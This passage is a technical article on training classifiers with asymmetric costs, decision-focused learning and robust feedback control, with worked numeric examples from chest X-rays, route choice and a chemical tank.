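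Users of the same model may have different costs, and those costs may change. Suppose a model gives a patient a 5% chance of pneumonia. A hospital where a missed case costs 99 times as much as a false alarm has a threshold of 1%, so it follows up, while a clinic where the ratio is 9 to 1 has a threshold of 10% and does not. If an epidemic fills the hospital's beds and makes each false alarm ten times as costly, the hospital can raise its threshold to about 9% without retraining the model. With three or more possible actions there is no single threshold, but the user can still calculate the expected cost of each action and choose the one with the lowest.

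Weighted training can lead to the same decisions by another route. If every case of the event counts $w$ times as much in the cross-entropy as every other case, an ideal model outputs

$$p_w=\frac{wp}{wp+(1-p)}$$

instead of $p$. This passes 50% exactly when $p$ passes $1/(1+w)$, which for $w=99$ is 1%. So an ideal model would produce the same decisions either way, and the choice matters only because real models are imperfect.

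The weighted output is no longer a probability of the event, but anyone who knows $w$ can recover one by dividing the odds by $w$. A doctor who skips this step and applies the 1% threshold to the output of a model trained with 99-to-1 weights counts the costs twice, and will follow up every patient whose true risk is above about 1 in 9,800.

### A direct comparison on X-rays and photographs

Autor and colleagues ran the kind of test that claim 2 requires. They used the formula for $p_w$ to apply the costs to the unweighted model's predictions.

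For the medical test they used a 121-layer neural network and 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or with no finding. In four experiments they weighted one disease 99 times as heavily as every other class. In a fifth they weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. There they gave the 99-to-1 weight to the class that was hardest to recognise, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They repeated each training procedure five times.

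The results were scored by weighted loss and classification utility, both averaged over the five runs. Weighted loss is the cross-entropy with the unequal weights, which is what weighted training minimises. Classification utility is the total weight of the cases that the model labels correctly, so it is closer to what a user gains.

| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
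|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (lung shadowing) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All classes, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

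Adjusting after training gave a lower average weighted loss than weighted training in all seven experiments, even though weighted training minimises that loss. In every experiment except infiltration, the worst run of adjusting after training had a lower weighted loss than the best run of weighted training.

The effect on decisions is less consistent. Utility rose by 5.8% for pneumonia, 2.3% for pneumothorax and 4.0% in the experiment with inverse-frequency weights. It rose by less than 1% for maple trees, hardly changed for cats and did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. Small differences are expected because a better probability improves a decision only if it crosses a threshold, and the CIFAR-10 model had little room to improve. Average utility never fell, so the results support adjusting after training as a default. The evidence that weighting leads to noticeably worse decisions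 comes from three experiments on one set of X-rays.

Those experiments also depend on few pneumonia cases. Pneumonia made up about 0.3% of the training images. If the rate was the same in the test set, its roughly 18,000 images contained about 55 cases. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that utility depends heavily on single observations of a rare class. They also report each run at its best point on the test data, which makes both methods look better than they would in use.

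Without the adjustment, the unweighted model did worse than the weighted one on both measures for pneumonia. An engineer who compared the two this way would wrongly conclude that the loss weights had helped the network learn something about pneumonia.

### Why heavy weights can hinder learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating what a model learns about a case from the prediction it then makes. Weighting the loss corrects the prediction, but it also changes how much the loss falls when the model learns something new.

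With a weight of 99, true probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50% become weighted predictions of 50%, about 92% and 99%. True probabilities above 10% all map to weighted predictions between about 92% and 100%, so better information about the patient hardly changes the prediction or the loss.

For example, suppose a model gives every patient in a group the same risk, then learns to divide them into two halves with different risks. The table shows how much the expected loss falls, in nats, if the model makes the best prediction before and after the split. The weights are 1.98 for pneumonia and 0.02 for everything else, which average 1.

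| Risk before | Risks after | Fall in loss, unweighted | Fall in loss, 99-to-1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% and 70% | 0.082 | 0.0034 |
| 10% | 5% and 15% | 0.0145 | 0.0029 |
| 1% | 0.2% and 1.8% | 0.0037 | 0.0041 |

Weighting cuts the benefit of the first division by a factor of about 25 and that of the second by about five, but slightly raises that of the third. The paper likewise notes that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Multiplying both weights by a constant would not restore the lost incentive, because engineers would have to make the training steps smaller to match.

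This explains the worse weighted loss well, but it explains worse decisions less well. A doctor who follows up everyone above 1% risk makes the same decision for patients at 30% and 70%, so losing the distinctions that weighting discourages doesn't affect her decisions. She does have to tell 0.2% from 1.8%, and weighting slightly encourages that distinction.

The X-ray network, however, had to choose among many diagnoses, and a large weight on pneumonia leaves little reward for telling the other diseases apart. Some of the same researchers had earlier tested a yes/no version of the pneumonia task and found statistically significant but economically small effects. That result fits an explanation based on the number of classes, so the case against weighting is weakest for a yes/no alarm.

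Statistical noise may also contribute. Only about 190 of the roughly 64,000 training images showed pneumonia, and giving each of them a weight of 99 makes the average loss depend heavily on their peculiarities. A common rule of thumb for the effective size of a weighted sample, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about 3,500 images.

Autor and colleagues reject a similar explanation because, if it were true, unweighted training would do better even without the adjustment. But unadjusted predictions estimate a different quantity, so they could have a higher weighted loss even if they contained more information. Both explanations are reasons to train without weights and adjust afterwards.

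### When the model is too simple for the facts

A separate decision rule works only if the predictions are right where the decision changes. A flexible model trained on plenty of data may be accurate there. A misspecified model, one whose family doesn't contain the true relationship, must be wrong for some inputs, and the training loss determines which ones.

In Liu's example of a driver choosing between two roads, the best-fitting line led to the wrong switching point. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens.

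Suppose there are seven equally common traffic conditions, numbered 0 to 6. The main road always costs 1. The back road costs 8 in condition 0 and 0.5 in each of the others, so the driver should take the main road only in condition 0. An engineer who may use only a straight line to predict the back road's cost from the condition number $x$ gets these results:

| Prediction of the back road's cost | Mean squared error | Wrong choices in seven | Average cost of a trip |
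|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line, $3.98-0.80x$ | 4.3 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Line chosen for its decisions, $4.5-3.75x$ | 108 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Model that can represent the sudden drop | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

With the least-squares line, the driver also takes the main road in conditions 1, 2 and 3. The cost of 8 in condition 0 pulls the line upwards, although the driver would avoid the back road there whether it cost 8 or 3. Fitting that cost more closely doesn't help the driver choose, and it makes the line less accurate near the switching point.

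The second line leads to the right choice every time, even though it is absurd as a forecast, predicting a cost of −18 in condition 6. It would be a poor model to pass on to anyone else. If the main road's cost fell to 0.4, the driver should always take it, but a driver using this line would still take the back road in five of the seven conditions, compared with only two using the least-squares line.

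The third row suggests trying a better model before changing the loss, because a model that can represent the drop leads to the right choices at either price. Liu also recommends collecting data near the switching point, where it reduces decision errors more than data spread evenly over all conditions.

### Training on the decision itself

Decision-focused learning, the subject of Liu's tutorial, trains a model on the cost of the decisions that its predictions lead to. The basic version uses the smart predict-then-optimize (SPO) loss, which Elmachtoub and Grigas introduced:

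$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPO}}(\hat c,c)=c^\top w^*(\hat c)-c^\top w^*(c).$$

Here $c$ lists the true costs, $\hat c$ lists the predicted ones, and $w^*(\cdot)$ is the best decision for a given list. The loss is the true cost of the decision based on the prediction, minus the lowest cost possible with hindsight. If the back road costs 0.5 and the model predicts 2.4, the driver takes the main road and the loss is 0.5. If the model predicts 0.9, the driver takes the back road and the loss is zero.

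Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model in the direction that lowers the loss. The SPO loss gives no such direction, because small changes in the prediction usually don't affect it. Changing the prediction from 2.4 to 2.3 leaves the driver on the main road, so the loss stays at 0.5 and its gradient is zero. The loss changes only by jumping when the prediction crosses 1. Averaging over uncertain costs does not help. Liu shows that the expected loss also has a zero gradient for almost every prediction.

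Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smoother or sloping substitute. The best-known one for this problem, SPO+, is convex and never falls below the SPO loss. If the driver's prediction for the back road is $\hat c$, it works out as

$$\begin{cases}\max(0,\,2\hat c-1.5) & \text{if the back road costs } 0.5\\ \max(0,\,9-2\hat c) & \text{if it costs } 8.\end{cases}$$

At a prediction of 2.4 for a true cost of 0.5, SPO+ is 3.3 and falls as the prediction falls, so gradient descent can reduce it. SPO+ is zero in all seven conditions for the line $4.5-3.75x$ in the table.

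Training may require solving the whole optimisation problem again for every case at every step, which is slow for something like a delivery network. Some researchers avoid this by training a second neural network to imitate the solver, but that network's errors then affect the training too. Another difficulty is that the true costs may be only partly observable.

### How quickly each approach learns

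The SPO loss also discards information. Predictions of 0.1 and 0.9 for the back road get the same score, so the model can learn from a training case only which side of the switching point the cost was on and how much the wrong choice would lose. This focuses a simple model on the decision, but it wastes data if the model could have learned the costs themselves.

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) studies problems where the cost is linear in the uncertain quantities, as it is for the driver. It compares training an ordinary predictive model and plugging its output into the optimisation with training directly on decision performance. Regret, which is how much worse a decision does than the best one available, falls significantly faster with more data under the plug-in approach.

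A rough argument shows why plug-in predictions can do so well. Suppose a model's predictions are typically off by $\varepsilon$. The driver picks the wrong road only when the two true costs are within about $\varepsilon$ of each other, and then loses at most about $\varepsilon$. If near-ties are not unusually common, the chance of one is also proportional to $\varepsilon$, so expected regret is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, and halving the prediction error cuts it to about a quarter. The proof in Hu and colleagues also relies on a limit on how common near-ties are in any particular problem.

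This advantage depends on the model family containing the true distribution. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub and Lam, 2023) compares three methods on a broad class of nonlinear problems with large samples. When the family contains the true distribution, estimating the distribution before optimising gives the lowest regret, choosing the model parameters by their decision results comes second, and using the past data directly, with no model of the distribution, comes last. The first method's advantage over the second holds across the whole distribution of regret, so large regrets are less likely too. When the family doesn't contain the true distribution, the order of the three methods reverses.

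The newspaper shop, with its normal demand and 9-to-1 cost ratio, shows how large the difference is. Suppose it has 100 days of records. If it fits a normal curve and orders that curve's 90% quantile, estimation error adds about 0.32 to the minimum expected cost of 35.1. If it orders the 90% quantile of the recorded demands, the added cost is about 0.51. Choosing the normal curve whose order would have been cheapest over those 100 days gives essentially the same order as using the records directly, so the two methods based on decision results perform about equally here.

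Now suppose demand is 80 copies on 85% of days and 200 on the other 15%. If the shop still fits a normal curve, it gets a mean of 98 and a standard deviation of 43, and orders about 153 copies at an expected cost of about 126. If it instead ordered the 90% quantile of a few hundred days of records, it would almost always order 200, at an expected cost of 102. More data would not improve the order based on the normal curve. Wrongly assuming a normal distribution therefore costs the shop about 24, compared with the roughly 0.2 it saved when that assumption was right. However, a shop that looked at its records would notice the two kinds of day and could model them separately.

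### Losses that emphasise the likely thresholds

An engineer can also let the costs influence training without distorting the probabilities. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, start from the fact that costs are rarely known exactly, so the threshold $p^*$ is uncertain too. They average the misclassification cost over the thresholds that a user might end up with. The cost for any one threshold jumps when the prediction crosses it, but the average is smooth and has the gradient

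$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p}=(p-y)\,w(p),$$

where $p$ is the prediction, $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and $w(p)$ reflects how likely $p$ is to be the threshold and how large the costs would then be. If the event's true probability is $\eta$, the average gradient is $(p-\eta)\,w(p)$, which is zero at $p=\eta$ whatever the weights. These losses are therefore proper scoring rules, and $w$ only determines where an imperfect model tries hardest to be accurate. Class weights of 99 to 1, by contrast, change the answer even for an ideal model.

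The paper mostly takes $w$ from the Beta family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. A uniform $w$ gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor. Cross-entropy corresponds to $w(p)=1/(p(1-p))$, which puts the most weight near 0 and 1.

*Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Komisarenko, 2026), describes experiments in which networks trained on Beta losses had lower misclassification costs than networks trained on cross-entropy, and often higher accuracy. The tuning experiments compared 63 Beta losses under 99 assumptions about the costs, on six yes/no image tasks such as telling birds from frogs. Noise added to the images kept the tasks from being too easy.

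Training on the loss that matched the assumed costs rarely gave a competitive result. The best all-round choice was Beta(25, 25), which was among the ten best losses for 53% of the cost measures. This loss treats the two kinds of error alike and concentrates its weight on probabilities near 50%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points.

Across nine datasets, Beta(25, 25) had an average accuracy rank of 1.2 among four losses, compared with 3.3 for cross-entropy. In distinguishing ships from cars, for example, it raised accuracy from 83.1% to 85.2%. Its advantage over cross-entropy was statistically significant for accuracy and log loss, but its advantages over two other modified losses, label smoothing and focal loss, were not.

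These results show that cross-entropy is not always the best proper loss for a limited network, but not that the loss must be matched to the user's costs, since the balanced loss beat the matched ones. Komisarenko found the balanced loss less reliable when costs are extreme. On a set of chest X-rays with costs centred on a 10% threshold, it did 3% worse than the best of the usual losses. At a 1% threshold, the weight $w(p)$ under Beta(25, 25) is about $10^{-34}$ of its value at 50%, so the loss puts almost no penalty on confusing a risk of 0.5% with one of 2%.

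### Weighting compared with ignoring the costs

Babii and colleagues report the largest savings from weighted training among these studies, for American judges' decisions to release or detain people awaiting trial. They used 11,181 records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether each defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They took the costs of detention and of new crimes from a published cost-benefit analysis, so the costs varied with the alleged crime and the length of detention. They also doubled several costs for Black defendants, to represent a policymaker who gives extra weight to a disadvantaged group.

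Weighting each case by its costs reduced the total cost of logistic regression's decisions on the test data by 12%, from 6,680 to 5,909. For a neural network with two hidden layers, the cost fell by 13%, from 6,256 to 5,442. The weighted logistic regression identified 206 of the defendants who reoffended, compared with 178 without weighting, but it also wrongly flagged 143 people instead of 105.

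The unweighted models in this comparison were traditional symmetric ones, so the savings show that using the costs is better than ignoring them. Autor and colleagues also found this when they left out the adjustment. The savings don't show that the costs should be used in training rather than in a separate decision rule.

The area under the ROC curve also suggests that the weights did not help logistic regression learn more about risk. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, and it was 0.69 without weights and 0.67 with them. This is only weak evidence, because the weighted scores also reflect costs that differ between defendants. The extra weight for disadvantaged groups is a value judgement that a city might want to revise, which would be easier if the model estimated risk alone.

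The network with the lowest cost, however, used a hinge loss, which penalises cases on the wrong side of a boundary or too close to it. Such a network learns which side of the cost threshold a case falls on and doesn't estimate the probability. An engineer who uses this loss has to include the costs in training, because the network produces no probability to compare with a threshold afterwards.

### How to choose

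The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Weighted training wins easily against a model whose user ignores the costs. Against a flexible model with a correct decision rule, it tied or lost in the experiments on X-rays and photographs. The best case for putting the costs into training is a model that can't be accurate everywhere and has to serve one known decision. An engineer can apply this as follows:

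1. If the model can output probabilities, train it with an unweighted proper loss and put the costs in the decision rule. This matters most when several users share the model or the costs are likely to change.
2. Check calibration near the threshold on cases that the model has not seen, and correct it if necessary. Modern networks trained on cross-entropy are often overconfident. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a constant fitted to separate data. With a constant of 2, a stated risk of 0.1% becomes 3.1%, which would reverse a decision at a 1% threshold.
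3. If the predictions are still wrong near the threshold, try a more flexible model or collect more cases there.
4. If neither is possible, train a second version with the costs in the loss. For a yes/no decision, a proper loss that emphasises the relevant thresholds keeps the probabilities usable. For choices such as routes or schedules, use a surrogate such as SPO+.
5. Give each version its own best decision rule and compare what their decisions cost on new cases, over several training runs. Keep the cost-weighted version only if it saves more than the runs differ by chance.
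6. If the model can't output probabilities, put the costs into training from the start, and plan to retrain it whenever they change.

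## Allowing for a wrong model: what control theory recommends

In feedback control, a controller such as a thermostat or an autopilot repeatedly measures a system, compares the measurement with a target and acts to shrink the difference. Each action changes the situation the controller faces next. Engineers usually design the controller from a mathematical model of the system and often judge it by the average squared deviation from the target. Squared deviation is a symmetric loss and the model is never exactly right, and control theorists have spent decades working out when this combination is safe.

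Take a chemical tank whose temperature a sensor reads once a minute. Let $x$ be the number of degrees above the target. A minute later the deviation is

$$x'=ax+u+w,$$

where $u$ is the heating or cooling that the controller adds and $w$ is a random disturbance with mean zero and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of one degree. The number $a$ is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next minute. If $a=1.2$, the reaction gives off more heat as it warms, and a deviation that nobody corrects grows by 20% a minute.

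### When acting on the mean is optimal

Suppose the controller should minimise the expected squared deviation. Because $w$ has mean zero,

$$E[(ax+u+w)^2]=(ax+u)^2+\sigma^2.$$

The best action is $u=-ax$, which cancels the expected deviation. Larger noise raises the cost but doesn't change the best action, so the controller can treat the disturbance as if it were certain to equal its mean. Acting as if the best estimate were the truth is called certainty equivalence.

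Herbert Simon (1956) and Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, extended this to decisions over many periods. Under certain conditions, the first action of the best strategy is the one a planner would choose by setting every uncertain quantity to its mean. Hansen and Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, describe the practical benefit, which is that the planner can first solve the problem as if the future were known, then replace the unknown values with the best forecasts. Similarly, when the sensor is noisy, the controller uses the mean estimate of $x$.

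This result is the strongest argument for symmetric training. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the mean, and this kind of controller needs only the mean, however large the noise. But the result depends on several conditions, and the tank example shows what happens when each one fails.

Certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the outcome will equal its mean, requires a quadratic cost. If overheating does more harm than cooling, the operator might use the linex loss. The controller should then aim below the target by an amount that depends on the noise. For $c=1$ and normal noise, that amount is half a degree. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* give a case where acting on the mean can have an average cost almost three times the optimum. The outcome is −1 with probability 99% and 99 with probability 1%, so its mean is 0. The only possible actions are −1 and +1,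 and the cost is the distance between action and outcome. Both actions are equally far from the mean, so a controller that acts on the mean could choose either, but the average cost is 1 for −1 and 2.96 for +1.

The dynamics have to be linear. If the heat released grows with the square of $x$, the mean of $x$ isn't enough to predict the heat. The same is true of flood damage that grows with the square of the water's height.

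The noise has to be additive, meaning its size doesn't depend on the action. Suppose instead that the cooling system's strength varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 50%. The expected cost becomes $(ax+u)^2+0.25u^2+\sigma^2$. The best action is then $-ax/1.25$, which corrects only 80% of the deviation because a larger correction adds more noise.

The model also has to be right. In the tank example, the controller needs the true value of $a$, but an engineer has only an estimate.

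### What one wrong number costs

Call the estimate $\hat a$. The controller sets $u=-\hat a x$, which leaves

$$x'=ex+w,\qquad e=a-\hat a.$$

The error $e$ is the share of each deviation that the controller fails to remove. Once the tank has settled down, the variance $V$ is the same from one minute to the next, so $V=e^2V+\sigma^2$ and

$$V=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-e^2}.$$

Suppose the product spoils if the temperature strays more than three degrees from the target, and the noise is normal.

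| Model error $e$ | Variance | Chance of being more than 3 degrees off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 19% |
| 1 | grows without limit | approaches 100% |

Small errors do almost no harm. Even $e=0.5$ is tolerable on average, although for a tank with $a=1.2$ it means estimating $a$ as 0.7, which wrongly implies that deviations die away by themselves. By the same formula, the controller goes from poor to ruinous as $e$ rises from 0.9 to 1.

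The average squared deviation also understates the harm at the threshold. An error of 0.5 raises the variance by a third but more than triples the chance of spoiling the product.

### Why the naive method can win

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves the general version of the top half of that table. It covers systems with many state variables, where matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the state evolves and how the actions affect it. An engineer estimates both matrices to within an error of $\varepsilon$, then designs the controller as if the estimates were exact. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. Dean and colleagues had earlier designed a robust controller that allows for model error, and their bound on its extra cost is proportional to $\varepsilon$.

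The square arises because the cost is flat at its minimum. A model error of $\varepsilon$ shifts the controller's settings by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near the best settings a small shift changes the cost only in proportion to its square. The exact formula that Mania and colleagues use for this step multiplies the squared shift by the variance of the state. For the tank it gives an extra cost of

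$$\frac{e^2\sigma^2}{1-e^2}.$$

Halving an error of 0.1 cuts this to a quarter, from 0.0101 to 0.0025, as the theorem predicts. Halving an error of 0.9 cuts it to about one seventeenth, from 4.26 to 0.25, because the square rule does not hold for errors that large.

The difference between $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$ matters most to an engineer who can collect data. The estimation error $\varepsilon$ usually shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ observations, so the extra cost of certainty equivalence shrinks like $1/N$, while the guaranteed bound on the robust controller's extra cost shrinks only like $1/\sqrt N$. Collecting a hundred times as much data would cut the extra cost of certainty equivalence by a factor of 100, but the robust controller's bound by a factor of only 10.

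A similar gain appears when the controller has to learn while it runs. It must add random changes to its actions to find out how the system responds, which worsens its performance. If these changes have variance $s^2$ over $T$ steps, the total regret under certainty equivalence is roughly $1/s^2+Ts^2$. The best choice, $s^2=1/\sqrt T$, gives a regret of about $\sqrt T$. The robust controller's guarantee leads to about $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the regret is 1,000 under certainty equivalence, compared with 10,000 under the robust controller's guarantee.

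These comparisons are between upper bounds, but Mania and colleagues report that earlier experiments showed the same pattern. The experiments also showed the drawback of certainty equivalence, which needs a much smaller model error than the robust controller before anyone can guarantee that it keeps the system stable. Mania and colleagues conclude that allowing for model error matters when the uncertainty is moderate.

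How small the model's error must be depends on the system. In a simple example, actions have a tiny effect on the system, which the engineer estimates as zero. The estimate is almost exact, but the design problem has no solution because, according to the model, no action can stabilise the system.

### Stability margins

Control engineers measure this kind of safety by the stability margin, which is how far the real system can depart from the model before deviations start to grow without limit. If the control action, here cooling, is $m$ times as strong as the model assumes, the gain margin is the range of $m$ over which the system stays stable. The phase margin is the delay the system can tolerate, expressed as an angle.

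Controllers that minimize a quadratic cost tolerate model errors well if the sensors measure the whole state. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, showed that these controllers withstand large changes in the system, including some nonlinear ones. The usual figures are a phase margin of at least 60 degrees and stability for any gain multiplier $m$ above one half.

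The one-half comes from a short calculation. Let a controller act continuously on $\dot x=ax+u$, with $a$ positive, and let it minimise the integral of $qx^2+ru^2$, where $q$ and $r$ are the weights on deviations and on effort. The best rule is $u=-kx$ with

$$k=a+\sqrt{a^2+q/r}.$$

This $k$ is always more than $2a$. If the actuator has $m$ times its modelled strength, deviations shrink as long as $mk>a$, so any $m$ of at least one half is enough. The quadratic cost therefore produces a safety margin even though the designer didn't specify one.

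A controller that acts only at intervals is less protected, because an excessive correction does damage before the next reading. With $a=1.2$ and a correct estimate, the tank is stable for $m$ between 0.17 and 1.83.

The guarantee no longer holds when the controller has to estimate the state. The standard design combines the quadratic controller with a Kalman filter, which merges each noisy measurement with the model's prediction of the last action's effect. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) reports that this combination has no guaranteed margins.

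His proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let $q$ be the weight on deviations and $s$ the intensity of the disturbance. The controlled system is unstable whenever

$$m>1+\frac{1}{(2+\sqrt{4+q})(2+\sqrt{4+s})}.$$

An actuator 5.6% stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable when $q=s=1$, and about 0.01% is enough when $q=s=10{,}000$. Each of these controllers is optimal for its own model. In Doyle's example, lowering the weight on effort or assuming larger disturbances shrinks the margin, though engineers had often made these changes hoping to make a design less sensitive. Doyle advised designers to test the margins of each design, and suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, which gives up some accuracy under the model in return for robustness.

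Mania and colleagues' theorem also covers controllers that use estimated states, and it doesn't contradict Doyle. For any one system, a sufficiently small error does little harm, but no single threshold works for all of Doyle's examples. The theorem's conditions reflect this. One of them divides the permitted error by the eleventh power of a number that measures the size of the system's matrices. If that number is 3, the divisor is 177,147. The proof requires this condition, and the real margin may be much wider, but an engineer can't use the theorem to show that it is.

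### Penalising the exponential of the cost

One remedy keeps the quadratic cost $C$ but penalises large totals more than proportionally. David Jacobson proposed in 1973 that the controller minimise

$$J_\theta=\frac1\theta\log E\left[e^{\theta C}\right],$$

with $\theta>0$. For small $\theta$ this is close to $E[C]+\frac{\theta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(C)$, so $\theta$ sets a price on variability. As $\theta$ approaches zero, the criterion returns to expected cost.

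In the tank, suppose effort also costs something, so that the cost over the next minute is $C=ru^2+x'^2$. With normal noise, the best action is

$$u=-\frac{ax}{1+r(1-2\theta\sigma^2)}.$$

The noise now affects the action, so the simple form of certainty equivalence no longer holds. With $r=1$, the controller corrects half of the expected deviation at $\theta=0$, two thirds at $\theta=0.25$ and five sixths at $\theta=0.4$.

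At $\theta=0.5$ the criterion becomes infinite for every action and can no longer rank the options, because the exponential penalty grows faster than the normal distribution's tail shrinks. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive Utility* call this point "neurotic breakdown", because the decision-maker's pessimism completely overrides the known statistics.

Model error lowers the value of $\theta$ at which the tank's criterion becomes infinite. Over a long run with free control, that value is $\theta=(1-|e|)^2/2$, which gives 0.5 for a perfect model, 0.125 at $e=0.5$ and 0.005 at $e=0.9$. If an engineer picked $\theta=0.25$ as a cautious setting, the criterion would be finite on the model but infinite on a real tank with an error of 0.5.

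### A game against the disturbance

H-infinity control drops the probabilities altogether. It treats the disturbance as an opponent who can choose any $w$ but pays $\gamma^2w^2$ for it, and it looks for the action that does best against the opponent's best reply:

$$\min_u\max_w\;\left[ru^2+(ax+u+w)^2-\gamma^2w^2\right].$$

If $\gamma$ is above 1, the opponent's best reply is $w=(ax+u)/(\gamma^2-1)$, which pushes the temperature further in the direction it was already going. Substituting this back gives

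$$u=-\frac{ax}{1+r(1-1/\gamma^2)}.$$

This is the risk-sensitive action, with $1/\gamma^2$ in place of $2\theta\sigma^2$. The breakdown at $\theta=0.5$ corresponds to $\gamma=1$, where the penalty on disturbances is so small that the opponent can do unlimited harm. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, established the link for general systems. Many controllers can satisfy the same H-infinity bound, and the one that maximises a certain entropy measure is the long-run risk-sensitive controller. So an engineer can arrive at the same design by assuming normal noise and giving extra weight to large costs, or by assuming nothing about the noise and planning for an opponent.

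The bound limits the worst ratio of deviation to disturbance, each measured as the square root of its sum of squares over time. For the tank with free control, the worst ratio is $1/(1-|e|)$.

| Model error $e$ | Standard deviation under random noise | Worst ratio of deviation to disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 10 |

When $e$ is positive, a steady disturbance is the worst kind. Random shocks partly cancel, but at $e=0.9$ a constant leak of one degree a minute eventually leaves the tank ten degrees off target.

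A bound on this ratio also protects against errors in the model. In $x'=ex+w$, the model error adds the term $ex$, which enters the equation in the same way as the disturbance $w$. If the system never amplifies disturbances by more than a factor $g$, a model error smaller than $1/g$ can't make $x$ grow without limit. For the tank designed with the correct model, $g=1$, so any error below 1 is safe, even if it changes from minute to minute.

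Hansen and Sargent point out that a robust planner can keep the same two-step method, changing only the forecasting step to allow for a wrong model. In the tank, the controller still minimises squared deviations, but it uses a forecast in which the disturbance makes things worse.

Both remedies penalise $x$ and $-x$ equally, so they protect against large deviations but no more against overheating, the dangerous kind, than against cooling.

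### Putting safety in the constraints

A common way to protect one side is to keep the cost symmetric and restrict what the controller may do. Suppose the tank must never exceed a certain temperature, the disturbance is at most one degree in either direction, and the model error is at most 0.5. The deviation can then never exceed $1+0.5+0.25+\dots=2$ degrees, so the operator sets the target two degrees below the limit. The controller can still minimise squared deviations from this new target. If the model error could be 0.9, the target would have to be ten degrees below the limit.

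Control engineers call this constraint tightening. They often use it in model predictive control, where the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The margin can start small and widen for later steps. In the example, the planned temperature has to stay 1 degree below the limit after one minute, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three.

Normally distributed noise has no largest disturbance, so the operator has to accept some risk. A margin of three standard deviations leaves a 0.13% chance of being above the limit at any given minute. That margin is 3 degrees with a perfect model, 3.5 at $e=0.5$ and 6.9 at $e=0.9$. These figures differ from a one-off margin because the controller's own errors add to the spread.

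A control barrier function does a similar job one step at a time. It is a function $h(x)$ that is positive where the system is safe and zero at the limit, such as $h(x)=3-x$ for a limit three degrees above the target. An ordinary controller proposes an action $u_0$, and a filter then finds the nearest permitted one:

$$\min_u\,(u-u_0)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x')\ge(1-\eta)\,h(x).$$

With $\eta=0.5$, the temperature may rise by at most half of the remaining room each minute. If it is one degree above the target, it may rise to at most two degrees above the target in the next minute. If a disturbance could add one degree, the temperature predicted without the disturbance must be at most one degree above the target. The formula combines a symmetric squared cost with a one-sided constraint.

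The barrier protects the tank only if the controller can always satisfy the constraint. Suppose $a=1.2$, the cooling system can remove at most 0.5 degrees a minute, and a disturbance can add as much as 0.2. The controller can keep a deviation $x$ from growing under the worst disturbance only if $1.2x-0.5+0.2\le x$, which means $x\le1.5$. Above 1.5 degrees, repeated bad disturbances will carry the tank past the limit whatever the controller does. A barrier at 3 degrees would therefore let the tank warm beyond the point where the controller can guarantee its safety, and an engineer who underestimated $a$ would set the barrier too high.

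### Decisions from prediction sets

All these methods start from some assumption about how wrong the model can be. Conformal prediction replaces that assumption with a check on recent data. It scores how poorly a trained model predicted the true outcomes in a separate set of calibration cases, then chooses a cutoff that, say, 95% of those scores fall within. For a new case, the prediction set contains every outcome whose score is within the cutoff. The set contains the truth at least 95% of the time however bad the model is, although a bad model produces large sets. This guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

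In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) asked how to act on such a set. Their decision-maker wants a guarantee of the form "with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the result will be worth at least $\nu$", with the average $\nu$ as high as possible. They proved that the best policy is always to build a suitable prediction set and then choose the action whose worst result within the set is best.

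Their medical test used chest X-rays with four possible labels. The scores for two of them show how the rule works.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
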